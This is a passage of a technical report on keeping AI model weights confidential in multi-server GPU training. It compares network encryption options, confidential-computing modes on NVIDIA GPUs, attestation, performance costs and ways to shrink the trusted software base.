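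The protocol groups endpoints into secure domains. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) sets rules for joining a domain, limiting the lifetime of its keys, deriving new keys and rejecting replayed packets. All members of a domain share a group key and trust each other. This suits the GPUs of one training job, which have to exchange weights anyway, but one compromised member exposes the whole domain's traffic. Operators should therefore give each job its own domain.

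Reports disagree about whether encryption is always on. heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* describes every connection as encrypted by default, while BTW Media lists transport security as optional. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* says a job can include encrypted domains, which also suggests that encryption is optional. An operator should assume encryption is off until the configuration and a test show otherwise. SemiAnalysis also describes a trusted service that creates and ends jobs, and this service belongs in the inventory.

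The specification is still being corrected and clarified. In January, the consortium corrected its pseudocode for building a 256-bit key to match the reference implementation, according to Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026). In July, it clarified how to create a mask used with derived keys, according to its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026). If two suppliers interpreted such a passage differently, their adapters couldn't decrypt each other's packets. That would stop a job without exposing its weights, but it might tempt someone to turn encryption off.

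Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Complete Layer (UET-TSS-IP-369)* describes a circuit design that chip makers can build into their adapters. The circuit keeps the keys in its own memory and marks packets for dropping if it can't process them. It also has a bypass mode and a mode that authenticates data without encrypting it, so an adapter that contains the circuit doesn't necessarily encrypt weights.

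### sRDMA, an earlier design

*sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2020) presented a way for adapters to encrypt RDMA in July 2020, when IPsec did not yet support RDMA. NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 Dx introduced IPsec over RoCE a month later. sRDMA is still of interest because it also works on native InfiniBand and protects individual queue pairs.

The application gives each queue pair a key and chooses either authentication alone or authentication with encryption. The adapter then adds a security header after the normal RDMA header. It can also derive the keys for many queue pairs from their protection domain's key.

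The main difficulty was that RDMA's 24-bit packet sequence numbers repeat too soon to serve as nonces. An adapter that sends 200 million packets per second runs through all of them in about 80 milliseconds. sRDMA therefore has both ends keep a 64-bit counter, which would last almost 3,000 years at the same rate. They send only the lowest 24 bits, and the receiver can work out the rest because packets arrive roughly in order.

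The researchers built sRDMA on a Broadcom programmable adapter with eight ARM processor cores. The host sent plaintext to the adapter, which protected each packet and passed it to a second adapter. That one checked the packet and wrote the data into the remote machine's memory. The speed of this prototype depends on its small processors and says little about a modern adapter. The costs in space carry over better:

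| Design | Stored per connection | Added to each packet | Share of a 4 KB packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 0.8% |
| sRDMA | 26 bytes | 16 bytes | 0.4% |
| sRDMA with a shared domain key | 10 bytes, plus one 16-byte key | 16 bytes | 0.4% |

The obstacle to encrypting RDMA was getting fast encryption circuits into adapters. These bandwidth overheads were always too small to justify leaving it unencrypted.

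### Data processing units

A DPU can run MACsec or IPsec for its server. Boreham (2022), in *Using DPUs to encrypt traffic per VM*, describes a university's setup in which BlueField-2 DPUs encrypted traffic at the network layer, leaving more of the host's processors for virtual machines. Marvell's *Zero-Overhead Kubernetes Encryption* applies the same approach to IPsec in container clusters.

Because the key stays out of the host, an intruder with administrator rights on the server can't take it and use it to decrypt traffic captured elsewhere, though they can still read the weights in the server's memory. This protection holds only if the operator has locked the DPU's management functions against the host.

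Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, a talk at the Linux networking conference Netdev, demonstrated encrypted RDMA on Marvell's OCTEON DPU. The data takes the following route:

1. A program on the host registers memory, and the DPU sets aside a "shadow" buffer of the same size.
2. For each transfer, the data moves from host memory over PCIe into the shadow buffer, still in plaintext.
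3. Linux's software version of RoCE, running on the DPU, builds the packets.
4. The MACsec hardware encrypts the packets just before they leave.

This adds a plaintext copy in the DPU that ordinary RDMA doesn't have. The slides describe the encryption as running at line rate, the full speed of the link, but give no measurements. Software RoCE may well be slower than the encryption hardware. The demonstration used host memory, so it doesn't show that the method works with GPUDirect RDMA.

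The scheduling may be the more useful contribution. A Kubernetes job can request a machine that has both RDMA and MACsec, and the scheduler won't place it on one without both. Inavolu and Hasan stress that the advertised capability has to match the path the data takes. Otherwise, a host might report working MACsec while its RDMA traffic leaves through an unprotected port.

NVIDIA advertises much higher speeds. In Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, the company says that DOCA, its software platform for DPUs, supports end-to-end encryption at up to 800 Gb/s without using the host's processors. The announcement doesn't specify a protocol or packet size, or link the figure to RDMA. A buyer should ask for a test with NCCL traffic between GPUs.

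### Encrypting in software

Software can encrypt weights before they reach the adapter, which works on any network. If the CPU does the encryption, the weights have to pass through host memory, and the job loses the main security benefit of GPUDirect RDMA. Taranov and colleagues add that the adapter can't discard forged packets, because it doesn't have the key. With one-sided transfers, a replayed write would reach memory before any software could check it.

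The loss of speed can be severe. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) reports that rented machines with confidential GPUs supported neither RDMA nor GPUDirect. Their traffic went through the CPU at no more than 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s on ordinary machines. At 3 GB/s, each server in the 128-GPU example would take 11 minutes to receive the 1.98 TB from one all-gather. The paper also cites an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec. The bandwidth and IPsec figures come from earlier studies and reflect particular setups, not a limit on what hardware encryption can do.

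Encrypting on the GPU keeps plaintext out of every other component, but the communication library has to support it. An all-gather is well suited to this because it doesn't change the data. Each GPU could encrypt its shard once with a group key, and the others could pass the ciphertext along the ring and decrypt their own copies. A reduce-scatter is harder because each GPU has to decrypt the incoming gradients, add its own and encrypt the result before passing it on.

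*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 that sends and receives 50 GB/s would need:

100 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.4%

of its computing power. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and probably too low for a program running on the GPU. The divisor is the chip's peak rate for matrix arithmetic, and AES can make little use of the matrix units. A dedicated encryption circuit could come much closer to it.

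### How much encryption a server needs

A server with eight 400 Gb/s adapters can send 400 GB/s while receiving another 400 GB/s. To protect all of this traffic, the server has to encrypt and decrypt at those rates.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured AES-256-GCM on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors. One core reached about 13.9 GB/s with the cipher alone, and about 10 GB/s when it also had to move the data to or from a GPU. They did not measure RDMA between machines, but the rates show what a CPU would have to do:

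| Encryption by | Rate | Source of the figure | Needed for 400 GB/s each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CPU core, cipher alone | 13.9 GB/s | Independent measurement | 58 cores |
| One CPU core, in a working data path | About 10 GB/s | Independent measurement | 80 cores |
| Google's 1RMA adapter | 12.5 GB/s | Google | 32 adapters |
| NVIDIA's DOCA platform | Up to 100 GB/s | NVIDIA | 4 DPUs, or 8 if the rate covers both directions |
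| Rambus' Ultra Ethernet circuit | Up to 200 GB/s | Rambus | 2 circuits, or 4 if the rate covers both directions |

The server in the study has 128 cores, so the CPU could in principle keep up if it had little else to do, but memory bandwidth would be a tighter limit. To send data through the CPU, the GPU writes it into host memory, a core reads it and writes back the ciphertext, and the adapter reads the ciphertext. These four passes at 400 GB/s take 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and receiving takes another 1.6 TB/s. The main memory of a two-processor server provides roughly 1 TB/s. The processors' caches can absorb some of the traffic, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

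Encryption is even slower for small transfers, because each transfer has a fixed setup overhead. In the same study, the rate was 9.64 GB/s for 64 MB transfers, 4.93 GB/s for 256 KB and 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB. NCCL sends pieces of up to 512 KiB, so software that encrypted them one at a time would be well below the best rate.

Encrypting in the adapter's hardware avoids these problems because each adapter handles only its own 50 GB/s in each direction. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes an adapter in Google's production data centres that encrypts at its full 100 Gb/s and can change keys with little disruption. Today's 400 Gb/s adapters need four times that rate, and NVIDIA and Rambus both claim to exceed it. However, the fast figures all come from suppliers, and the independent figures are for CPUs.

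### What cloud customers can assume

Cloud customers' RDMA traffic may not be encrypted by default. Google's 1RMA work shows that the company has encrypted remote memory access within its own data centres, but not that it encrypts RoCE traffic between the GPU machines it rents out. Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Lambda and others as adopters of NVIDIA's confidential computing. Customers may be able to choose that product, but its adoption doesn't show that these providers encrypt RDMA on every machine.

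A provider's statement that it encrypts traffic between virtual machines doesn't establish that RDMA traffic is encrypted, because RDMA may take a different path. The customer needs the provider to state in writing, for the exact machine type, whether RDMA traffic is included, where encryption starts and stops, and who holds the keys. If the provider holds the keys, encryption protects against other tenants and people with physical access to the cables, but not against the provider.

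### Adding encrypted gradients

Switches that add gradients, such as those with NVIDIA's SHARP, can't add gradients encrypted with an ordinary cipher such as AES-GCM. AES-GCM encrypts data by XORing it with a pseudorandom stream. XOR treats each bit separately, while addition carries from one bit to the next, so adding two ciphertexts doesn't produce a valid encryption of the sum.

Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023), in *HEAR*, solve this with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Their method for integers adds a random number to each value instead of using XOR. All calculations wrap around at a fixed size, like hours on a clock. Each GPU adds its own random number n and subtracts its neighbour's:

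cᵢ = xᵢ + nᵢ − nᵢ₊₁

The last GPU adds only its own random number. When the switch adds all the ciphertexts, every random number except the first cancels out, leaving the sum of the values plus n₀. The GPUs subtract n₀ to get the sum.

Suppose three GPUs hold the values 3, 2 and 4, the random numbers are 7, 12 and 5, and calculations wrap around at 16. The GPUs send:

- 3 + 7 − 12 = −2, which wraps around to 14
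- 2 + 12 − 5 = 9
- 4 + 5 = 9

The switch receives only 14, 9 and 9. It adds them to get 32, which wraps around to 0. Subtracting 7 gives −7, which wraps around to 9, the correct sum. In the real system, AES generates new random numbers for every value and every all-reduce.

On the Piz Daint supercomputer, HEAR reached up to 9.5 GB/s per machine, compared with 11.1 GB/s for the normal all-reduce, and kept about 80% of normal throughput on up to 1,152 processes. In training simulations, each iteration took 3% to 31% longer, with the largest slowdown for an image model whose communication consists entirely of all-reduces. The throughput tests added integers, and the training simulations added 32-bit floating-point numbers. Both used CPUs and a 100 Gb/s network, so the results don't show how HEAR would perform with GPUs and SHARP.

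The method works less well with floating-point numbers, the usual format for gradients. The switch needs modified arithmetic for them, the results lose a little precision, and the encryption is weaker. An eavesdropper guessing the significant digits of a 32-bit number succeeds about 3.6 times in 10 million, compared with 1.2 times for a blind guess. All GPUs also use the same random factor for a given position, so an eavesdropper can tell when two of them send the same value there. Converting gradients to integers first would avoid these problems, but the GPUs would have to agree on a scale, and rounding might affect training.

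HEAR also doesn't detect tampering, so a hostile switch could change a gradient even though it can't read it. Chrapek and colleagues describe a way to authenticate sums of integers, but it could more than triple the amount of data, which would cancel the benefit of doing the addition in the network. They know of no equivalent for floating-point numbers. For a frontier training run, it's safer to turn SHARP off and use ordinary encryption than to depend on HEAR as it is now.

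### Checking that packets are encrypted

A configuration file shows what an operator requested, so checking that traffic is actually encrypted also requires a packet capture, which should be taken outside the host. Ordinary capture tools on the server often miss RDMA traffic because it bypasses the kernel. If the adapter does the encryption, a capture on the host can also show plaintext even though the cable carries ciphertext.

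With IPsec, PSP or Ultra Ethernet, a copy of the traffic from a switch port is good enough. With MACsec it isn't, because the switch has already decrypted the frames, so the test needs a tap on the cable. The packet headers give a first indication:

| Traffic | What a capture shows |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted RoCE version 2 | UDP port 4791, followed by a readable RDMA header |
| MACsec | Ethernet type 88E5, with the IP header hidden |
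| IPsec | IP protocol 50, or UDP port 4500 |
| PSP | UDP port 1000 |

MACsec and IPsec can both run with authentication only, so a packet with the right header may still carry unencrypted contents. A better test is to fill a buffer in GPU memory with a known pattern, send it over the same path as the weights, and search the captured traffic for the pattern. This test should first run with encryption off, to confirm that the capture would reveal the pattern. Checking whether the packets look random is less reliable, because trained weights already look fairly random.

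A test of the encryption should cover every adapter, because a job can use all eight and one misconfigured adapter exposes an eighth of the traffic. Between tests, an operator can compare the number of bytes each adapter has encrypted with the number it has sent. A gap larger than headers and management traffic can explain means some data is leaving in plaintext.

Finally, the operator should remove the key at one end while the test pattern is being sent. The transfer should stop. If it continues, the adapter has fallen back to plaintext, and a failed key update during a real job could expose the weights without causing an error.

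## Keeping plaintext inside the GPU

Encrypting traffic in the network adapter protects weights on the cable, but an intruder with administrator rights on the host can still read them inside the server. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The job runs in a virtual machine whose memory the host can't read, and the GPU blocks access from anything outside that virtual machine. The network adapter is outside it too, so NVIDIA's protected modes rule out GPUDirect RDMA. A job that fits in one server can run without it, but a training run across many servers loses the fast path between its GPUs and the network.

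### The protected virtual machine

To provide this protection, a GPU needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). These features isolate a whole virtual machine from its host. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host software never has. The training program, NCCL and NVIDIA's GPU driver all run inside the virtual machine.

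Weights are in plaintext in the GPU's own memory, where a hardware firewall keeps other devices and the host away from them. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read through the H100's 16 MB register window four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% with protection off to 0.02% with it on. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and NVIDIA has not documented the purpose of most of them.

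The virtual machine and the GPU can't read each other's protected memory, so they exchange data through bounce buffers, which are areas of ordinary host memory that both can reach. Loading weights takes three steps:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and puts it in a bounce buffer.
2. One of the GPU's copy engines, the units that move data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
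3. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the piece, decrypts it and writes it into protected GPU memory.

Each direction of transfer uses its own key. Both ends count the messages and use the count in decryption, so a replayed message fails its check. An intruder on the host who copies the bounce buffers gets only ciphertext. Weights in host memory are therefore not a warning sign here, unlike in an ordinary job.

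### Attestation

The owner of the weights needs proof that the GPU is genuine and that its protection is on. Gu and colleagues trace how an H100 provides it:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, and uses that key to sign a report.
3. A verifier in the virtual machine checks the certificates behind the signature and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked.
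4. The verifier compares the report's measurements with reference values, which also come from NVIDIA.
5. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

A model's owner can use attestation to control where the model is decrypted. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes releasing the decryption key only after both the CPU and the GPU pass attestation. The model then stays encrypted in storage, and a machine that fails attestation can't decrypt it.

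This doesn't stop such a machine from joining a running job. NCCL admits any process that has the right identifier and a free rank, whether or not its GPU has passed attestation, and the other members would send it shards. The scheduler should require a valid attestation report before it assigns a rank to any machine, including a replacement.

The GPU's ready flag can't replace the attestation report. According to the August 2025 release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the GPU sets this flag by itself in a developer mode that reopens the performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing. Attestation fails in this mode, so an operator who checks the report will notice.

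### NVIDIA's modes

| Mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | NVLink traffic | GPUDirect RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, on Hopper and Blackwell | 1 | None | No |
| Protected PCIe, on Hopper | 8, with their four NVLink switches | Unencrypted | No |
| Multi-GPU, on Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | No |

In single-GPU mode, GPUs can't exchange data directly, so every collective operation has to leave the virtual machine, which can be very slow. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a test with NVLink disabled in which NCCL ran over TCP at about 10 MB/s. Transferring a 2 TB model at that rate would take more than two days.

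Protected PCIe puts all eight GPUs of a Hopper server into one virtual machine. NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. No other tenant shares the NVLink connections, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so the main remaining threat is someone who can tap the server's circuit board. The NVLink switches handle plaintext weights, so they belong in the trusted computing base.

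NCCL is the only GPU communication library that NVIDIA supports in Protected PCIe mode, so jobs that depend on NVSHMEM or on a transfer engine such as NIXL are unsupported. Direct transfers between GPUs over PCIe don't work either, and separate processes can't share GPU memory through CUDA's usual mechanism.

Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits in their NVLink hardware, and the feature reached customers' servers in stages. Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight GPUs in August 2025, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from that month, each virtual machine could still use only one GPU. A user later reported in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink on driver 590. NVIDIA now lists the feature for its HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers.

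A B300 server can also be divided among tenants, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two protected virtual machines side by side. Each had two GPUs, and only those two were visible to it. Data moved between the GPUs in one of the machines at 510 GB/s. Tenants share the NVLink switches, so encryption matters more than in Protected PCIe.

Both multi-GPU modes also block NVLink multicast, which lets a switch copy data to several GPUs. NCCL's NVLS method needs multicast, so the NVLink switches no longer sum gradients. This slows large all-reduces somewhat, but it removes one place outside the GPU where the gradients must be readable.

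### Why GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing. It isn't on their separate list of features that a future release might enable. NVIDIA's operations guide, first published in November, also lists it as unsupported (NVIDIA, 2025).

GPUDirect RDMA is restricted because it gives an adapter the access that the firewall is designed to prevent. An exception for the adapter would send plaintext weights over a bus that the attacker may be watching, to a device that the virtual machine can't verify. A driver update alone therefore can't safely lift the restriction.

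Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that turning on GPU protection still blocks GPUDirect RDMA outright. They used driver 595.71.05, which came out on 28 April according to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026). An operator with a newer driver should check its release notes. NCCL's log can also help: if the entry for a network connection ends in "/GDRDMA" on one of these systems, the GPU is probably not in a protected mode.

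Without the direct path, a piece of a shard takes a longer route between two protected servers:

| Step | What happens | What an intruder on the host can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sending GPU encrypts the piece and writes it to a bounce buffer | Ciphertext |
| 2 | The virtual machine decrypts the piece into its own memory | Ciphertext |
| 3 | The virtual machine encrypts it for the network and passes it to the adapter through shared memory | Ciphertext, but plaintext if the operator hasn't set up network encryption |
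| 4 | The network carries it to the other server | The same as in step 3 |
| 5 | The receiving virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for the GPU | Ciphertext |
| 6 | The receiving GPU decrypts it into protected memory | Nothing |

Step 3 is easy to miss. Confidential computing encrypts traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, but leaves software in the virtual machine to encrypt network traffic. NCCL's socket transport has no encryption, so a job could pass attestation on every server and still expose plaintext weights to the host and the network. The operator needs an encrypted tunnel that starts inside the virtual machine, because the adapter would encrypt the weights only after they had left it as plaintext.

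The detour is slow and involves six rounds of encryption or decryption, compared with two when the adapters encrypt. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s per GPU in one test but only 3.5 GB/s in another. In the 128-GPU example, moving each GPU's 248 GB through the bounce buffers for one all-gather would take 25 seconds at 10 GB/s or 71 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, plus the time for network encryption. A 400-gigabit adapter would transfer the same data in about 5 seconds.

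Some of that loss is avoidable. Yin and Wang found that transfers within one CUDA context, a program's session with the GPU, run one at a time even if the program tries to overlap them. Using many contexts raised the speed on a B300 from 11 to 34 GB/s. They applied this to loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 59 GiB of weights, and cut the time from 287 to 8.4 seconds. NCCL would need a similar redesign to benefit, and even 34 GB/s is below what one 400-gigabit adapter can carry.

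The conflict matters much less for inference. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Such a model can run in a single protected virtual machine, with all its regular weight traffic on encrypted NVLink. But the weights still have to be loaded into the virtual machine. During reinforcement learning, each inference server in WeightBridge's largest test needed about 0.5 TB for every update. Eight GPUs loading 10 GB/s each would take more than six seconds to load that much, compared with a minimum of 1.3 seconds over the ordinary network.

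### TDISP and IDE

Two PCIe standards are meant to replace the bounce buffers. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a protected virtual machine verify a device and then admit it to the protected area. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. A GPU admitted this way can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. The processor and the GPU must both support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic.

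NVIDIA's white paper is inconsistent about whether customers can use TDISP yet. It describes TDISP as an alternative for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but a later passage describes it as a future feature. Asad and Grunseid found in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their B200 system, so buyers have reason to ask for a demonstration on the exact server model.

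GPUDirect RDMA requires a GPU that supports TDISP, and the network adapter must also join the protected area. Asad and Grunseid expect the direct path to become available once a platform supports both, but they had no such system to test.

TDISP would restore speed, but the adapter would again hold plaintext weights, because IDE protects data only on the link and the adapter decrypts whatever it receives. The adapter's closed firmware would then return to the trusted computing base, and the adapter would have to encrypt the weights again before sending them.

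Plaintext would stay inside the GPUs only if the sending GPU encrypted the weights for the receiving GPU, so that both network adapters carried ciphertext. The GPUs' copy engines already have the circuits to do this, but on the H100 they get their keys from a session between the GPU and its own virtual machine. GPUs in different servers would need a way to verify each other and agree on a key.

### Vera Rubin and AMD

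NVIDIA has announced rack-wide protection for its Vera Rubin generation, covering the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. A rack has 72 GPUs, nine times as many as a protected Blackwell virtual machine. A 2 TB model sharded over all of them would take up about 28 GB per GPU, and its weights could move between the GPUs without passing through a network adapter.

The announced protection does not cover traffic between racks, which leaves through network adapters. A DPU could encrypt that traffic, but the weights would first have to get from a protected GPU to the DPU, which is the same problem that blocks GPUDirect RDMA today. A buyer needs to know whether GPUDirect RDMA works with the rack's protection switched on and, if it does, which device would hold plaintext.

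Hybrid sharding suits this design well because each rack holds a complete copy of the model and only gradients cross between racks. The gradients still need encryption, and weights would still leave the rack in checkpoints and reinforcement-learning updates.

In the systems described here, AMD supplies the CPU. SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine on that CPU and can work with NVIDIA's GPUs, while SEV-TIO is AMD's version of TDISP for its processors. Neither protects the memory of an AMD GPU unless the GPU has matching features, so a server advertised with SEV-SNP may protect only the CPU's side of the job. An operator of AMD GPUs should ask AMD whether the specific model can join a protected virtual machine and whether it encrypts its xGMI links.

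### What the protection costs

Two studies of training with protected GPUs seem to contradict each other. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that protection made iterations on four GPUs take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small language model from 2019. Asad and Grunseid found slowdowns of only 1.11 to 1.24 times on eight B200s.

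| | Lee and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 8 B200s |
| Encryption between GPUs | Emulated by programs running on the GPUs | NVLink's own hardware |
| How the job was split | Data parallelism | Tensor or expert parallelism |
| Models | Image models, BERT and GPT-2 | A 41B dense model and a 43B mixture of experts |
| Time compared with no protection | 8.68 times on average, 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL | Dense: 1.13 times in bf16, 1.24 times in FP8. Mixture of experts: 1.11 times |
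| Traffic between servers | Not measured | Not measured |

Most of the gap comes from the emulation. No public driver supported several protected GPUs in one virtual machine when Lee and colleagues did this work, so they wrote GPU programs to encrypt and authenticate the traffic. Part of the authentication in AES-GCM is hard to do in parallel, so it is poorly suited to a GPU's general-purpose circuits. They checked their programs against an H100 and came within 16% for the image models and about 1.3% on average for the language models. But that check used a single GPU, so it didn't test whether the programs matched NVIDIA's hardware for traffic between GPUs. The results also don't describe a Hopper product, because none of NVIDIA's Hopper modes encrypts NVLink.

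The test job also made encryption unusually expensive. In a ring all-reduce among n GPUs, each GPU sends and receives in 2(n − 1) steps, encrypting once and decrypting once in each step. If an iteration has k all-reduces, the number of these operations per GPU is:

4 × k × (n − 1)

Each iteration of GPT-2-XL had 142 all-reduces, so each of the four GPUs encrypted or decrypted 1,704 times. Each GPU processed only one training example per iteration, which left little computation to hide the delay. Combining the gradients into larger batches reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. For fully sharded training, which sends weights as well as gradients, the researchers report a 21% slowdown on two GPUs.

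Asad and Grunseid's figures are the better guide to current hardware. They summarise the loss for NCCL operations as about 10%, but their measurements show all-reduce bandwidth falling from 185 to 156 GB/s with NVLink encryption, or 16%. The same amount of data then takes about 19% longer to send. If NVLink encryption accounts for the whole slowdown of the dense bf16 job, as they conclude, that job must have spent roughly 70% of its time waiting for communication. A job that spends less of its time waiting should lose less. Lee and colleagues found that communication took at most 2.6% of GPT-2-XL's time without protection, so slowing that part by 19% would add only about half a percent. Many small transfers could add more, because encrypted NVLink takes about four times as long to deliver a small write.

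Asad and Grunseid attribute the larger loss in FP8, a one-byte number format, to shorter steps in which communication takes up a larger share. Their timings don't fit this explanation, because without protection an FP8 step took longer than a bf16 step (14.5 seconds versus 13.95). The 24% slowdown may therefore be due more to that software setup than to the number format.

Neither study includes the detour through the bounce buffers and the network, because each used GPUs in a single machine. Asad and Grunseid explicitly did not measure transfers between servers. Lee and colleagues extended their emulation to eight GPUs, where the average slowdown reached 16 times, and expected encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck beyond one server. An operator therefore can't forecast the cost of a 1,000-GPU run by multiplying by 1.13. For sharded training, the estimate of 25 seconds instead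 of 5 for each all-gather is a more realistic starting point.

Protection slows inference much less when it runs on one server. NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on a B300 server with a 397-billion-parameter model. Losses can be far larger with poorly adapted software, because protection adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU gives the GPU work. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34% to 39% with an unmodified version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. After changes to the software, the loss was typically about 1% for another model on a single GPU.

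### What still has to be trusted

Confidential computing removes the host from the trusted computing base for secrecy, but most of the software that handles weights remains in it:

| Component | Ordinary GPUDirect RDMA | Protected virtual machine on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and administrators | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Network adapter and network switches | Trusted, unless encryption keeps plaintext from them | Not trusted, if the virtual machine encrypts its network traffic |
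| Training program, NCCL and its plugins | Trusted | Trusted |
| Linux kernel and GPU driver used by the job | Trusted | Trusted, inside the virtual machine |
| Processor and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted, including TDX or SEV-SNP |
| GPU and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted |
| NVIDIA's certificates and reference values | Not used | Trusted |
| Software that configures the NVLink switches | Trusted | Trusted, and outside the tenant's attestation |

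NVIDIA's GPU kernel modules, the largest piece of open code in the inventory, move into the virtual machine and stay trusted. The Linux RDMA code may no longer be needed. A flaw in PyTorch or a malicious NCCL plugin still exposes the weights. Attestation records what software started, so it won't detect an intruder who later takes over a process in the virtual machine.

The last row of the table applies only to servers that several tenants share. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, configures the NVLink switches. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can check its own GPUs but can't verify Fabric Manager or the routes it has set. NVLink encryption should limit the damage from a wrong route. An operator who needs to exclude the host completely should still ask NVIDIA whether the switches or Fabric Manager ever hold a key.

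Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in traffic between the virtual machine and an H100. They found that some control information crosses in plaintext, including pointers that an attacker could change to reorder, repeat or skip commands. The time a transfer takes can also reveal something about its size. None of these leaks exposed weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

The path that carries the weights was the hardest to examine because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw the software request the right keys but couldn't follow the data itself, and they listed the path's security as unknown. Asad and Grunseid recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB while 8.25 GiB moved from a GPU to the virtual machine, which suggests that all of the data had been encrypted.

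Encryption keys also need replacing on systems that run for months. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe automatic key replacement, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month exclude Protected PCIe and single-GPU Blackwell from it. In Protected PCIe, the operator must restart the virtual machine to get new keys. If the nonces run out first, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is safer than reusing nonces.

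NVIDIA's design is meant to stop physical attackers who probe the PCIe bus or the processor's memory bus, but not those who open the GPU package to reach the memory inside. The RTX PRO 6000 has memory chips outside the GPU package, and NVIDIA encrypts the data sent to them. The H100 and B200 hold plaintext in memory inside the package and rely on the packaging to protect it. The packaging is a strong barrier against a data-centre technician, but a much weaker one against a state that can take a running GPU to a laboratory or tamper with it before delivery.

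## Reducing the code that must be trusted

Confidential computing removes the host from the trusted computing base, but for now a job that spans several servers loses GPUDirect RDMA. Operators who can't accept that loss have other options, most of which remove components or keep plaintext away from them. The last option in the table instead makes stolen weights hard to send out.

| Option | Leaves the trusted base | Joins it | Main cost |
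|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off unused transports and plugins | Plugins, and host memory as a place where weights rest | Nothing | Jobs stop instead of falling back |
| Fix connections and registrations at start-up | Services that admit processes, once the job runs | A small supervising program | A new start-up after every failure |
| Purpose-built library | Most of NCCL | New code with no track record | Development, and changes whenever the cluster changes |
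| Encryption inside the GPU | Network switches and the subnet manager | A service that hands out keys | GPU time |
| Serving within one NVLink domain | The RDMA network | NVLink switches and their configuration | A limit on model size |
| Separate network with a metered exit | Nothing, but a failed component can't send the weights out quickly | The exit device | Less contact with other sites |

### Removing what a job doesn't use

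A job with working GPUDirect RDMA needs only one of NCCL's network transports. An operator can disable the others through settings, but their code stays in the process and another setting can re-enable it. Because NCCL is open source, the operator can instead compile it without the socket and shared-memory transports. If RDMA stops working, a job using this build fails, whereas the standard version might move its weights through host memory without warning.

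Plugins are separate files, so leaving them off the machine removes them completely. Profilers are easy to give up, but a net plugin may be the only way to use a cloud provider's network, and a tuner can be worth having for speed. Zheng points out that fixed settings don't fully replace a tuner, because a setting that forces the ring method applies to transfers of every size and slows the largest ones. Hosting Zheng's checked plugins takes about 2,500 lines of C and C++, plus the checker and compiler. These plugins are meant for policies the operator writes, so they guard against mistakes more than against attackers.

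Freezing a job's network setup after start-up also removes some exposure. NCCL sets up its rings and trees when it creates the communicator and reuses them for every collective operation, according to Hu and colleagues. Newer versions delay some connections until a job first needs them, but setting NCCL_RUNTIME_CONNECT to 0 makes NCCL open them all at the start. A supervising program can then close the ports the processes used to join and lower the Linux limit on RDMA objects to the number already in use. The process could still delete one memory region and register another, but a filter could block all further RDMA setup calls, since transfers don't use them.

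Large jobs break often. Llama 3's training broke every 2.8 hours on average, by Zheng's figures. Each time, the supervisor has to reopen the services, which gives an attacker another chance to pose as a replacement machine.

### A library for one cluster

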